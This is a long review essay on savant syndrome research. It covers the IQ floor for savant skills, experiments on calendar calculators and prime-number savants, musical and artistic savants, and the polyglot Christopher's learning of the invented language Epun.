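Howlin and colleagues found that nobody with a savant skill had a non-verbal IQ below 50. The earlier reports that Young cited gave a similar minimum of 50 or 60. If savant skills were fully independent of general ability, people with very low IQs would have them as often as anyone else.

Luck is unlikely to explain why nobody with a non-verbal IQ below 50 had a savant skill. The 93 people whose parents had reported on them had an average non-verbal IQ of 74. If their scores varied about as much as those in the Simons collection, around 16 of them scored below 50. If savant skills were equally common at every IQ, at 26 per cent, about four of those 16 would have had one, and the chance of finding none would be less than 1 per cent.

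But savant skills may still be possible below an IQ of 50. Suppose that a skill has a loading of only 0.3 on *g*, and that it counts as a savant skill if it is at least one standard deviation above the population average. About 15 per cent of people with average general ability would qualify, but fewer than 2 per cent of people 3.5 standard deviations below average, which corresponds to an IQ of about 48. Among 16 people at that level, the most likely number of savants would be zero, so a weak correlation can look like a minimum IQ in a small sample.

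Selection could produce the same appearance. The Montreal researchers acknowledged that their recruitment favoured people who could speak well, and people who cannot follow a test's instructions may never get an IQ score at all. A person with a severe disability may also never get the chance to try a piano or study a calendar, and nobody can report a skill that has had no chance to appear. Non-verbal IQ tests add a further problem, because they often include tasks such as block design. Someone with a superb spatial skill will do well on those tasks, and so is unlikely to have a non-verbal IQ below 50 in the first place. (Selection also works at the other end of the range. Howlin told The Transmitter that researchers know little about autistic people who manage well, because those people rarely come to their attention.)

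The IQ floor of 50 disappears when the question is looser. The American neurologist Isabelle Rapin asked parents of 125 autistic children, about five years old on average, whether their children had unusually well developed abilities. The children's average non-verbal IQ was 46, yet parents reported unusually well developed memory in 44 per cent of them and musical ability in 23 per cent. Many of these children must have had IQs below 50. But an "unusually well developed" ability need not be better than that of other five-year-olds, so few of them may have met Howlin's standard.

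Nadia probably met it, but she would not cooperate with most tests, so a survey that required an IQ score would probably have left her out.

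## Experiments on savants who calculate dates and prime numbers

Few savants can explain how they find their answers, so psychologists infer their methods from their response times and mistakes. Questions about dates and numbers suit this approach because each has one right answer and an experimenter can ask hundreds of them.

### How the calendar works

Weekdays repeat every seven days, so a date's weekday can be found by counting the days from a date whose weekday is known and taking the remainder after division by 7. An ordinary year has 365 days, which is 52 weeks and one day, so a date falls one weekday later each year, or two if a 29 February comes in between. Leap years come every four years, except that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, as 2000 was and 1900 was not.

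A year can begin on any of seven weekdays and can be ordinary or leap, so there are only 14 possible yearly calendars. A date moves forward one weekday each year, plus one more for each leap day. Over 28 years with seven leap days, it moves 35 weekdays, or exactly five weeks, so the calendar repeats. This cycle breaks across a year such as 1900 or 2100, which has no leap day. A span of 400 years has 97 leap days, and 400 plus 97 is 497, or exactly 71 weeks, so the calendar repeats every 400 years without exception. Within any year, September and December begin on the same weekday because they start 91 days, or 13 weeks, apart. March and November also match because they start exactly 35 weeks apart.

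Suppose somebody asks for the weekday of 18 September 1990. A person using a formula could count from Sunday 31 December 1899 and add up the days left over from whole weeks:

- 90 for the years 1900 to 1989, each of which leaves one day over
- 22 for the leap days from 1904 to 1988
- 5 for January to August 1990, which have 243 days, or 34 weeks and five days
- 18 for the day of the month

The total is 135, which is 19 weeks and two days. Two days after a Sunday is a Tuesday.

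Someone who knows the calendar's patterns can skip nearly all of this. If she remembers that 18 September 2018 was a Tuesday, she can tell at once that 18 September 1990 was too, because calendars 28 years apart usually match. Or she may remember that Christmas Day 1990 was a Tuesday. The same dates in September and December fall on the same weekday, so 25 September was also a Tuesday, and so was 18 September.

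### What each method predicts

A savant might use a formula, use these patterns, or simply remember the weekday of every date. Each method should leave different traces.

| Method | Response times | Errors and range |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering each date | Similar for all well-learned dates, slower for less practised ones | Few errors in the years studied, guesses outside them |
| Working through a formula | Slower when the arithmetic is harder, however near or far the date | Slips in arithmetic, over an almost unlimited range |
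| Using patterns | Fast when a pattern links the date to a known one, slower with each extra step | More errors with more steps, over a range wider than the years studied |

A savant could also memorise one anchor date in each month and count from it, in which case dates further from the anchor would take longer to calculate.

Most researchers doubt that calendar savants use formulas, because many of them can do only simple arithmetic. *An analysis of calendar performance in two autistic calendar savants* (Kennedy and Squire, 2007) pointed out that many can also answer reversed questions, such as the date of the second Monday of March 1983. A formula that turns dates into weekdays is not much help with those questions.

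Arithmetic tests can underrate savants. Yamaguchi (2009), in *Savant syndrome and prime numbers*, describes a boy from an earlier study who could name the weekday of a given date. When the researchers asked him for 1981 minus 1963, he guessed 9,000 and then 3, but he could usually tell them how old someone born in 1963 would be in 1981.

### Eight savants and the 28-year cycle

Neil O'Connor and Beate Hermelin carried out the first group experiment in 1984. *Memory in the Calendar Calculating Savant* (Heavey, 1996) reports that they asked eight savants about dates between 1963 and 1993. The savants took longer and made more mistakes the further a date was from the day of testing, in either direction. O'Connor and Hermelin argued that this ruled out pure memory, since a stored date from 1973 should be no harder to retrieve than one from 1983. They also pointed out that the savants could answer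 questions about future years, whose calendars nobody had yet published.

The argument from future years is stronger than the one from slow answers about remote dates. People are slower at things they have practised less, and savants have probably spent more time on recent years. Even someone who uses a formula can be slower on remote dates. *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator* (Minati and Sigala, 2013) describes YV, a mathematician with no impairment, whose formula takes about four additions and three divisions. The steps are much the same for any century, but in a true-or-false test YV got through 103 dates near the present and only 70 remote ones in the same time, and his accuracy fell from 97 to 77 per cent.

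In *Idiot savant calendrical calculators*, Hermelin and O'Connor (1986) tested whether savants' speed at calculating dates depends only on a date's distance from the present or also on the calendar's 28-year cycle. In 1984, they asked eight savants about dates in 2002 and 2012. The savants answered faster for 2012, which has the same calendar as 1984, although it was further away. For past dates, they answered faster for the closer year, 1966, than for 1956, although 1956 also shares its calendar with 1984. The savants seem to have remembered the recent past and used the cycle for future years.

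Hermelin and O'Connor also asked about pairs of dates in the same year. When the two months matched, six of the eight savants answered the second question faster. Some of this gain could have come from repeating the weekday they had just said. When Young and Nettelbeck repeated the test with three savants in 1994, the gain appeared only in leap years, which would not be expected under either explanation.

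In *The structure of savant calendrical knowledge*, Heavey, Hermelin and colleagues (2012) showed eight savants lists of eight dates, asked them not to work out the weekdays, talked to them for a minute, and asked them to recall the dates. The savants remembered an average of 5.9 dates when all the dates in a list fell on the same weekday, compared with 3.9 when the weekdays varied. Seven of the savants also saw dates spaced at regular intervals. They remembered an average of 6.3 dates when the spacing was 28 years, but about four when it was 11 or 17 years.

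The savants found a list of Easter Sundays, which depend on the moon, no easier than a list of other Sundays until the researchers told them what the dates had in common. Yet most of the savants could not say what linked the other lists either. Heavey and colleagues compared this to grammar, which people use correctly without being able to state the rules. Savants may learn the calendar's patterns similarly, by seeing thousands of dates with their weekdays.

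### DG and RN

Counting from anchor dates would produce small differences in response time that only a large number of answers could reveal. Earlier researchers had usually asked a few hundred questions at most. Kennedy and Squire tested DG, an autistic boy, on nearly 1,900 randomly chosen dates and RN, an autistic man, on 2,500. DG was nine when the tests began and had an IQ of 52. RN was 33 and had an IQ of 104.

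In the years they knew best, DG was right 82 per cent of the time and took 4.6 seconds on average, while RN was right 78 per cent of the time and took 5.5 seconds. Guessing would be right 14 per cent of the time. Each knew only the years of roughly his own lifetime and a few on either side, and neither seemed to use the 28-year cycle to work out dates outside that range.

DG was fastest and most accurate on the first and last days of the month, but he does not seem to have used them as anchors for working out other dates. He was no slower a week into the month than on the second. The stronger evidence is his results for 1993, a year he had not yet learned when the tests began. He could already give the weekday for the first of the month 83 per cent of the time in that year, but he was right on only 26 per cent of its dates overall. Someone who knows that 1 May was a Saturday can easily work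 out that 8 May was too, but DG apparently did not do this. Then, in the two and a half weeks between two sessions, his score for 1993 rose from 36.8 to 95.5 per cent.

Kennedy and Squire concluded that both savants had memorised the possible yearly calendars. Two further tests support this for DG. In one, they told him the weekdays of two dates in an unnamed year, for example that 22 January was a Wednesday and 5 October a Sunday, and asked him for the weekdays of other dates in that year. He got 78 out of 79 right. When they gave him a pair of weekdays that could not occur in the same year, he thought for an unusually long time and said it wasn't possible. In the other test, he saw one month of a year outside his range for one second, then named the weekdays of dates in other months of that year with 94 per cent accuracy.

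RN, whose IQ was 52 points higher, got only 11 out of 60 right when given two dates, about what he would get by guessing. He did little better after looking at a month's page for up to 30 seconds. He was also much worse on dates in May, June and July than in other months, as if he had learned those months badly. RN probably relied on memory too, but the evidence that he had learned whole yearly calendars is thin.

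### How much is memory and how much is rules

Some savants may rely on memory alone, without calendar rules. Heavey described a woman, blind from birth and with a verbal IQ of 51, who could give the weekday of any date in a five-year period and say what had happened on it. She practised whenever she had a spare moment, and could plausibly have memorised the roughly 1,800 dates. Hill (1975), in *An investigation of calendar calculating by an idiot savant*, also concluded that a man with an IQ of 54 relied on rote memory. His response times were much the same for every date and month across 23 years.

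Memory of this kind cannot explain much wider ranges. In the 1960s, American psychiatrists tested twins, George and Charles, whose IQs were between 60 and 70. George could name weekdays across almost 40,000 years. The psychiatrists thought he had learned 400 years by rote and converted other dates to that period by subtracting multiples of 400 years. Heavey objected that this would mean memorizing about 146,000 dates. But at six, George had spent hours studying a perpetual calendar, which prints the 14 possible yearly calendars and lists which one each year uses. He could have learned the 14 calendars and the list, which is far less to remember, though he still needed a rule to go beyond 400 years.

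Pring reported that the savant H.P. took 50.8 seconds to name the weekday of 7 January 613. The modern calendar did not come into use until 1582, so he is unlikely to have memorised the year 613. He could have converted it to 1813 by adding 1,200 years.

Most savants who name weekdays probably answer questions about familiar years largely from memory and use patterns to work out the rest. A savant who covers a wider range of years must use more rules. DG was unusual because he knew the yearly calendars well but made almost no use of the cycles that connect them.

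Brain scans fit this mixture but add little to the case for it. In 2009, Cowan and Frith scanned two savants with functional MRI, which uses changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Minati and Sigala reported that areas of the parietal lobes, near the top and back of the brain, were more active when the savants worked on dates than when they did arithmetic. The activity also increased for more remote dates. People use these areas for arithmetic, so the result suggests that the savants were calculating. But the same areas are involved in attention to places and in mental imagery, so a savant searching an imagined calendar page might produce similar activity. An earlier scan of one autistic savant, using a different technique, showed activity in frontal and temporal areas, which fits memory better than calculation.

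Minati and Sigala's scans suggest that one person can use both methods. For dates near the present, the busiest connections in YV's brain were mainly in visual and memory-related areas. For remote dates, they were mainly in frontal areas, which help people plan and control difficult tasks. The difference appeared only in the connections between areas, not in how active each area was, and YV is one man without autism. Still, he had learned a formula and practised it so much on familiar years that he may hardly have needed it for those dates.

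### Calendar calculators without an impairment

Dubischar-Krivec and colleagues compared three autistic savants with three calendar calculators who were not autistic. *Calendar calculating savants with autism* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that the savants could not explain how they calculated dates. Heavey and colleagues cited the study both as one that explains the skill by memory and as evidence that savants do not score unusually well on general memory tests. These findings are compatible because savants seem to have a good memory for dates in particular, as chess masters do for positions from real games. However, three people in each group are too few to show much about savants in general.

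Cowan gave a professor and a group of savants the same questions, and the results suggest that they used different methods. The professor matched the best of the savants on dates as far ahead as the year 820,000, Tes, a British education newspaper, reported. But he struggled to name years in which 1 March fell on a Wednesday, while the more able savants readily listed them in order. This would be expected if the professor used a formula and the savants knew which years shared a calendar.

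Naming the weekday of a date is also easier to learn than it looks. Rieznik and colleagues used it in *Dazzled by the Mystery of Mentalism* as their standard example of a feat that seems harder than it is. In *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism*, ordinary people were about 75 per cent accurate after 35 minutes of lessons. The psychologist Anders Ericsson, who studied expertise, argued that savants acquire their skills through practice, as other experts do. He cited a college student who had learned to name weekdays from a formula.

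Heavey replied that training a student shows only that the skill can be learned, not how savants learn it. She knew of no report of anyone teaching a savant to name the weekdays of dates, or even encouraging it. She also cited two ten-year-old boys with IQs of 90, whom O'Connor and Hermelin tested four times over 18 months. The boys were already as fast as adult savants and did not improve, which Heavey took as evidence that practice could not be the whole explanation. But they had been interested in calendars since the age of six and may have stopped improving by ten. Cowan followed two boys, aged five and six, who deliberately learned calendars. They knew the calendars for fewer than ten different years and took more than ten seconds to answer, but had already noticed some of the calendar's patterns.

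Practice probably explains most of a savant's speed and much of what he knows, but not why a six-year-old would want to spend hours with an almanac.

### A man who could find prime numbers

Prime numbers are a better test of calculation than dates because they do not repeat in a simple cycle. A prime is a whole number above 1 that divides exactly only by 1 and itself. The simplest way to test a number is trial division, which means dividing it by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on). The tester can stop at the number's square root, because two factors larger than the square root would multiply to more than the number. The square root of 991 is about 31.5, and none of the 11 primes up to 31 divides it, so 991 is prime. The number 989 looks similar but is not prime, because it equals 23 times 43.

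Hermelin and O'Connor (1990), in *Factors and primes*, studied a non-speaking autistic man of about 20, whom Heavey called M.A. They asked him to factor three- to five-digit numbers, pick primes out of lists, and generate primes. A man with a mathematics degree did the same tasks. The two men made about the same number of mistakes, often on the same numbers, but M.A. was much faster. The mistakes suggested that both men were ruling out numbers divisible by 3 or 11 and accepting many of the rest as prime.

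Anderson, O'Connor and Hermelin (1998), in *A specific calculating ability*, then tested whether M.A. identified primes by division or from memory. If he had memorised a list of primes, he should have recognised a prime quickly and taken longer over other numbers. If he was dividing, he should have rejected a multiple of 3 quickly and taken longest over primes, because he could accept a prime only after every division had failed.

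Anderson and colleagues timed mathematics students as they divided by different primes, and used these times to predict how long trial division would take for each number. They also predicted the response times of someone who relied on memory. The predictions for division fitted both the students' response times and M.A.'s, and the predictions for memory did not. The comparison is better evidence about a savant's method than most experiments on dates provide, because the two methods lead to opposite predictions.

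M.A.'s inspection time, a measure of how quickly a person takes in information, was also far better than his IQ would suggest, so his case cannot show that someone with slow mental processing could do the same. Welling (1994) noted in *Prime Number Identification in Idiots Savants* that M.A. also scored well on Raven's matrices, a test of non-verbal reasoning. His low IQ may reflect his lack of language more than his ability to reason.

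Yamaguchi was not impressed by the numbers used in the 1998 experiment. The largest was 993, and testing a number of that size means trying at most 11 primes. The last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5, which leaves nine divisions. Yamaguchi thought that M.A.'s earlier results were compatible with trying only 2, 3 and 5. M.A. probably did stop early, since a full test of a five-digit number can take 65 divisions and he answered within seconds and made mistakes.

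Yamaguchi's point makes the feat less astonishing, but it supports the idea that M.A. was calculating, because a person can do nine divisions in his head. Most people would still find them hard, and M.A. did them faster than a mathematics graduate.

Other savants may well rely on memory. Welling described an autistic girl who worked out the factors of one number after another. By age 13 she knew them for every number up to 1,000, so she could have passed the 1998 test without doing any division.

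### Sacks's twins

The most famous story about savants and primes concerns the twins George and Charles. In *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985), Oliver Sacks described finding them exchanging six-digit numbers with evident pleasure, and the numbers turned out to be primes. Sacks came back with a book of primes and offered the twins an eight-digit one, and they replied with nine-digit primes. He tried a ten-digit prime from his book, and they went on to 12-digit numbers and eventually 20-digit ones, which he could not check. By his account, neither twin could do simple arithmetic.

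If these reports were true, the twins' ability would be extraordinary. According to Welling, they took about five minutes over a ten-digit number. Testing a prime of that size by trial division takes between about 3,400 and 9,600 divisions, so they would have had to do at least 11 every second.

In a letter to a journal, Yamaguchi (2006) questioned Sacks's description of the book, pointing out that there are 50,847,534 primes with nine digits or fewer and more than 455 million with ten or fewer. Even at 5,000 primes to a page, a book of those up to nine digits would need about 10,000 pages. Sacks told Yamaguchi that he no longer had the book or his other materials from the time, and that it might have gone up to only eight digits. Such a book could exist, at more than 1,100 pages, but it could not have confirmed any nine-digit prime.

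The claim that the twins could not do arithmetic is also doubtful. The psychiatrists wrote in one report that the twins could not add or subtract single digits, but in a later one that George could add and subtract two-digit numbers.

Yamaguchi still believed that the twins had produced six-digit primes, and suggested that they used incomplete trial division, dividing by only a few dozen small primes. Testing the 25 primes below 100 would classify about 96 per cent of six-digit numbers correctly, but largely because most numbers are easy to reject. More than a third of the numbers that passed would not be prime. If the twins were as reliable as Sacks described, they must have done more than this or learned their primes from a list. They are also unlikely to have succeeded by luck, unless they exchanged very few numbers, since only about one in five six-digit numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9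 is prime.

One of the quicker methods uses a theorem of Pierre de Fermat, a seventeenth-century French mathematician. If an odd number *p* is prime, dividing 2 to the power *p* − 1 by *p* leaves a remainder of 1. For 7, 2 to the power 6 is 64, and dividing 64 by 7 leaves 1. For 9, 2 to the power 8 is 256, and dividing 256 by 9 leaves 4, so 9 is not prime. The method works for very large numbers because the person calculating can keep just the remainder at each step. Numbers that are not prime very rarely pass the test. But Yamaguchi doubted that the twins had found the method in a book, and thought that if they understood it, their diagnosis must have been wrong.

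Welling proposed that savants who cannot do arithmetic identify primes by seeing whether a collection of objects can form equal groups. That might work for 13 objects, but to identify a six-digit prime, the twins would have had to picture at least 100,000.

Nobody can now establish what the twins did, so Sacks's story is weak evidence for any theory of intelligence, and the part about very large primes provides no evidence.

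### Whether any of this is reasoning

In a modest sense, reasoning means using what one knows to answer a new question. DG did this when he worked out the weekdays for a whole year from two dates, and M.A. did it when he tested a number by dividing. The blind woman who had memorised five years of the calendar did not need to. A person who can't explain a method may still be reasoning, since many people can't explain how they recognised a bad argument.

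A harder test is whether a savant can learn a new rule and use it outside his usual subject. Pring and Hermelin (2002), in *Numbers and Letters*, tried this with Peter, an autistic man of 46 who could name weekdays across about 300 years. He already knew the position of each letter in the alphabet. They showed him five alphabets in a row, numbered from 1 to 130, then removed the display and asked him questions such as which letter went with 67. (Subtracting two alphabets, or 52, leaves 15, which is O.) Later they reversed the alphabet, and finally used three alphabets with the first and third reversed. A professor of mathematics and a university secretary also took part.

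Peter made no mistakes on any task. The professor was usually faster, but had to correct himself twice on the easiest one. The secretary managed a single ordinary alphabet, made many mistakes on the next two tasks, and did not attempt the last. Pring and Hermelin concluded that practice alone could not explain Peter's performance, because he had never done most of these tasks before. He had, however, practised adding in 26s, which is most of what the five alphabets required, so the reversed alphabets are better evidence for their conclusion.

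Peter could reason with unfamiliar rules, at least when they concerned numbers and sequences. But he scored 108 on Raven's matrices, slightly above average, and M.A. also did well on the test, so neither man is a clear example of someone who reasons well in one area but poorly in general.

DG, a calendar savant, had a non-verbal IQ of 53 and a verbal IQ of 58, and scored in the bottom tenth for arithmetic. His inferences about the calendar were quick and almost always right, though he may have made them by recognising which of the yearly calendars fitted rather than by reasoning step by step. Kennedy and Squire did not test whether he could make similar inferences about another subject. By the age of 15 he had lost interest in calendars and was memorising highway maps and the weather in various cities.

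## Experiments on savant music, drawing and language

Unlike naming the weekday of a date, improvising or drawing has no single right answer. Psychologists who study savant musicians, artists and linguists have therefore asked whether these savants understand how music, pictures and languages are put together, or just copy what they hear and see.

One way to test whether savants copy material or use the rules of their field is to compare their memory for material that follows those rules with their memory for material that breaks them. A tape recorder copies a tune and a string of random notes equally well, but a musician remembers the tune much better, because knowing what usually comes next leaves less to remember.

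### NP, Grieg and Bartók

NP, an autistic pianist with a verbal IQ of 62 and a non-verbal IQ of 60, could learn a piece as long as a sonata after hearing it three or four times. In 1985 John Sloboda, Hermelin and O'Connor asked him and a professional pianist of roughly the same age and experience to play two unfamiliar pieces from memory. As Heavey explained, one piece, by Grieg, was tonal, like most Western music. Tonal music has a home note, and its chords follow one another in familiar ways. The other piece, by Bartók, used only whole-tone scales, in which every step is the same size and no note sounds like home.

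The professional's error rate on the Grieg was ten times NP's, even though the professional attempted only half as much of the piece, but on the Bartók NP's error rate was four times the professional's. If NP's advantage were just a better memory for sounds, he should have done better on both. His mistakes in the Grieg also mostly preserved its structure, much as people who misquote a sentence usually keep it grammatical. Sloboda and his colleagues concluded that NP remembered music by its tonal structure, as musical prodigies with high IQs do.

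The experiment involved only two people and two pieces, and a professional may have played more music like Bartók's than NP had. In *The abilities of a musical savant and his family*, Young and Nettelbeck repeated the procedure with TR, the autistic boy with an IQ of 100. TR did well on whole-tone music too, although his improvisations kept to familiar rules. TR had taken lessons from an early age, so NP may have struggled with Bartók more because of the music he knew than because he was a savant.

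NP is still the more important case for the argument about general intelligence. The prime-number calculator M.A. and the calendar savant Peter both did well on Raven's matrices, but NP scored about 60 on both halves of an IQ test. Yet he had learned the structure of tonal music well enough to remember it better than a professional did.

### Chords, tunes and improvisation

Other savant musicians remember music better when it follows the usual rules. Heavey described J.L., a blind keyboard player with a severe intellectual impairment and paralysis on his right side. J.L. recalled sequences of notes better when they contained repeated patterns, and better still when pauses separated these patterns. He also recalled ordinary chords better than chords in which the experimenters had moved one note by a semitone, the smallest step on a piano.

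The American psychologist Leon Miller found a similar pattern in a much younger musician. *Determinants of Melody Span in a Developmentally Disabled Musical Savant* (Miller, 1987) describes a seven-year-old whose attempts to repeat short strings of notes depended on the strings' key, their complexity and whether they contained repeated patterns. Miller later argued in his book *Musical Savants* that such people are not phenomenal tape recorders.

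In 1995 Miller asked eight musical savants and eight controls to reproduce sequences of chords. Some sequences followed progressions common in classical music, and others were random. Both groups did better with the conventional sequences, and neither group did better overall. The savants' scores on digit span and vocabulary did not predict how well they reproduced the chords.

The effect of structure is the most convincing of these results, because it comes from comparing each person with himself. The other two are weaker because the groups were small. With eight people in each group, an experimenter would miss a difference of one standard deviation slightly more than half the time. Among eight savants, only a correlation above about 0.7 could be distinguished from chance, so general ability could have mattered quite a lot without Miller detecting it. Pring, Woolf and Tadic had the same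 problem when they compared savants with musicians and non-musicians. In one of their experiments the savants made no errors, but there were too few people to show that the savants were better than the musicians.

A person who knows the structure of music should also be able to predict what comes next. Grundy and Ockelford tested this with Derek Paravicini, a prodigious savant, by studying which notes he expected in a piece he had never heard. He was more likely to predict a note if the earlier notes strongly implied it. In *Studying Musical Savants*, Poulin-Charronnat (2015) questioned whether such exceptional individuals should be used to test theories of how people understand music. The objection is fair when a theory is about ordinary listeners, but it matters less here because the question is about savants.

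*Musical inventiveness of five idiots-savants* (Hermelin, O'Connor and Lee, 1987) compared five savants with verbal IQs between 50 and 69 to six children without impairments who had taken music lessons for at least two years. Both groups continued tunes, made up new ones, and improvised in a jazz or contemporary style. The savants' inventions were more complex, with better timing and balance. Hermelin and colleagues concluded that people of low general intelligence can use the rules of music both to reproduce music and to create it.

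The savants could clearly invent music, but two years of childhood lessons is a low standard for people chosen for outstanding musical skill. Hermelin and O'Connor's next study compared only one savant, who was blind and had an IQ of 40, with one professional musician. Both improvised on the same pieces by Grieg and Bartók that NP had played. Heavey reported that the savant played more freely and richly than the professional on the Grieg but returned to the main theme just as often. On the Bartók, both stayed within the whole-tone scale 90 per cent of the time. If the savant had known only the rules of ordinary tonal music, he should have drifted back into a familiar key. He seems to have worked out by listening which notes belonged in an unusual piece.

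### What savant artists do better

Savant artists are hard to compare with ordinary people because the two differ in both IQ and talent. Hermelin and O'Connor therefore used two comparison groups. One group had about the same non-verbal IQs and the same diagnoses as the savants, but no special talent for drawing. The other consisted of children without impairments who ranked in the top 2 per cent of their school for art.

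If the savants do better than people with similar IQs and as well as the talented children, the task depends on talent. If they do no better than people with similar IQs and worse than the talented children, the task seems to depend on IQ. Heavey reviewed a series of such experiments on eight savant artists, six of them autistic and two with autistic traits.

| Task | Savants compared with people of similar IQ | Savants compared with talented children |
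|---|---|---|
| Recognising and matching abstract shapes | No better | Worse |
| Copying abstract shapes or drawing them from memory | Better | About the same |
| Matching a picture of a common object to a raised outline, by touch | Better | About the same |
| The same task after a ten-second delay | No better | Worse |
| Drawing a common object after tracing its raised outline | Better | About the same |

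In the first two rows, the savants were better than people of similar IQ at drawing shapes from memory but no better at recognising them. This is surprising because most people can recognise shapes that they could never draw. Heavey suggested that drawing gave the savants access to images that they could not otherwise retrieve. A simpler explanation is that both groups remembered the shapes equally well, but the savants were better at drawing them. The savants were also better at copying shapes in front of them, which fits the simpler explanation because copying requires little memory.

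The savants also had good control of their hands. They were better than people of similar IQ at guiding a loop along a twisted wire and at putting a rod into holes without touching the sides. They were no better at drawing a line between two printed lines.

The division between drawing and recognition has exceptions. Savants were no better than people of similar IQ at drawing the Rey-Osterrieth figure, a complicated pattern of lines, from memory. They were better at identifying incomplete pictures of objects, which required no drawing. Heavey proposed that savant artists have an unusually rich mental store of what familiar objects look like, which would help them identify an incomplete picture of a teapot but not draw an abstract shape.

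The recognition tasks also may not depend on IQ. The talented children had the same non-verbal mental age as the savants, meaning they did about equally well on reasoning tests but at a younger age. They differed from the savants in diagnosis as well as IQ, so the savants' autism, rather than their lower IQ, could explain why the children recognised shapes better. To separate the two, an experimenter would need talented autistic people with high IQs, or talented people with low IQs who are not autistic.

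Two of the experiments bear on whether savant artists work like cameras. In one, the artists drew a model scene of toy animals, figures and objects. Their drawings were less accurate than the talented children's but had equal artistic merit. In the other, Pring and Hermelin asked savants and talented children to remember pictures related either by meaning, such as a wineglass and a bottle, or by shape, such as a wineglass and a tulip. Both groups remembered more when the pictures were related by meaning, and both also sorted pictures by meaning.

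This is hard to reconcile with Selfe's idea, based on Nadia, that weak concepts free a child to draw what she sees. But the eight artists could follow instructions that Nadia could not have, and their concepts were probably much better than hers. Heavey also pointed out that Pring and Hermelin had not tested anyone who matched the savants in IQ but lacked their talent, so they could not tell whether sorting by meaning was related to being an artist.

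One artist does seem to draw without knowing the rules. E.C., an autistic man with an IQ of 88 whom Mottron and Belleville studied, drew rotated objects more accurately than trained controls and was better at noticing when an object's perspective did not fit a landscape. Yet his drawings did not follow any known system of perspective. Mottron and Belleville thought he could draw what he saw because his knowledge of objects interfered less than other people's does. Savant artists may have reached similar results in different ways.

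### Christopher's sixteen languages

Languages are an unusual field for a savant. Christopher, an Englishman born in 1962, lived in sheltered accommodation because he could not look after himself. He had trouble doing up buttons and, according to *The Signs of a Savant* by Smith, Tsimpli and colleagues, could not play noughts and crosses. His non-verbal IQ scores ranged from 40 to 76, depending on the test, while his verbal scores ranged from 89 to 102. On a vocabulary test with an average of 100, he scored 121 in English, 114 in German, 110 in French and 89 in Spanish.

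The linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli began studying him in 1990. *Linguistic modularity?* (Smith and Tsimpli, 1991) reports that he translated passages from 16 languages, including Finnish, Turkish, Polish and Welsh, about as fast as people normally read aloud. Few professional linguists could have translated them all.

Christopher's translations were far from perfect. In an Italian story, he translated open drawers (*cassetti*) as "open cassettes". He translated the Hindi word *magar*, which can mean "but" or "crocodile", as "but" in a story about a crocodile. In a Finnish passage, a boy of thirteen who came out of a bookshop became "the thirty-second year of George". Christopher translated word by word and did not seem to mind when the result was nonsense. When Smith and Tsimpli asked him to read a passage through before translating it, he sat rigid with distress.

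His English was much better than these mistakes suggest. He made only two mistakes on a standard test of grammar, both in hurried answers. He also did very well on 35 short dialogues that required him to work out what people meant, such as whether Mary wants coffee when she says it would keep her awake. His only mistakes on these came when Smith and Tsimpli had switched the names in a question to trick him.

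To see how he learned, the linguists taught him Berber, a North African language that was new to him. *Learning the impossible* (Smith, Tsimpli and Ouhalla, 1993) reports that within minutes, and from only two relevant examples, he could change a verb from its feminine form to its masculine one, a detail of the kind beginners usually ignore. But although almost every Berber sentence he had seen put the verb first, he put it first in only one of the first twenty he translated. Berber allows the subject to come first, so these were not exactly mistakes, but he was using English word order.

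### An impossible language

Smith and colleagues then invented a language, Epun, to test the American linguist Noam Chomsky's theory that people are born with a universal grammar, which limits the forms human languages can take. Most of Epun was ordinary, but a few of its rules were unlike those of any language the linguists knew.

They reasoned that if Christopher had an intact language faculty but poor general reasoning, he should learn the ordinary rules and fail to learn the impossible ones. People with good general reasoning should learn both, since they could treat an impossible rule as a puzzle. Four first-year linguistics students therefore studied Epun too. Christopher had roughly monthly lessons for about nine months and believed that a few people in Nigeria spoke the language.

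| Impossible rule | Christopher | Students |
|---|---|---|
| To make a sentence negative, put the verb before the subject, with no word for "not" | Five of eight sentences wrong at first, then gradual improvement | No mistakes |
| In the past tense, put the object first | Word order wrong in all six sentences at first, and later in all seven | Only one made many mistakes |
| To add emphasis, attach an ending to the third word of the clause | Failed | All failed |
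| After "she and I", give the verb the ending for a feminine "they" | Learned it | One learned it |

Epun marks emphasis by adding an ending to the third word of a sentence. In the Epun for "The man did go yesterday", that word is the verb. If the man's name replaces "the man", the sentence is one word shorter and the ending moves to "yesterday". No known human language has such a rule, although a child who can count to three could apply it.

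Smith and Tsimpli wrote in Times Higher Education that their predictions were "generally borne out". They concluded that Christopher's case supported Chomsky's theory of grammar and showed that giving anyone a single IQ is "silly". They had already argued that he had a normal or enhanced language module, a mental system that works largely independently of general reasoning.

The past-tense results fit this conclusion well, but the other results fit it less well. The students should have solved the counting rule by general reasoning, but none did. Smith and colleagues suggested that people with less training in linguistics might have succeeded, since the students kept trying rules that made sense for a language. Christopher also partly learned the impossible negatives, and he learned the impossible verb ending better than most students. Yet he struggled with Epun's auxiliary verbs, which should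 have been easy because the linguists had modelled them on English.

Christopher was good at learning word endings, even strange ones, and poor at learning word orders that differed from English. Whether a rule changed endings or order therefore predicts his success better than whether the rule was possible in a human language, which does not predict it very well.

### Words without much syntax

The psychologist Elizabeth Bates (1997) made a similar point in *On Language Savants and the Structure of the Mind*, a critical review of the linguists' 1995 book about Christopher. She argued that his gift was mainly for words. He was best at vocabulary, then at the forms of words, then at syntax (how words combine into sentences), and worst at using language in context. If he had an exceptional faculty for grammar, syntax should have been one of his strengths.

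Bates also denied that Christopher's case showed that grammar is independent of general intelligence. Ordinary children learn most of their grammar between about eighteen months and three years of age, so it cannot require more general intelligence than a three-year-old has. Bates estimated that Christopher's non-verbal abilities were those of a child between five and ten. He might simply have normal language and a severe visual and spatial impairment.

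This seems right about his English, but it does not explain the other fifteen languages, since few people with normal language learn so many. Bates attributed those to effort. Christopher spent most of his waking hours on languages, and Bates compared him with an ordinary student who learned to repeat almost 80 random digits after about 230 hours of practice. On one translation test, Christopher came fourth out of 14 when compared with college students. Practice may well account for a result like that, but, as with the calendar savants, it does not explain why he wanted to practise so much.

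Christopher found conversation harder than translation. When Smith asked how he used his tape recorder, he replied mostly in single words, and when asked what the people on his Spanish cassettes talked about, he said, "Food, mainly." He talked more when the subject was languages, but often in phrases that sounded memorised from textbooks. He had several autistic traits, and since he did so well on the written dialogues, his difficulty was probably more with social interaction than with understanding what people meant.

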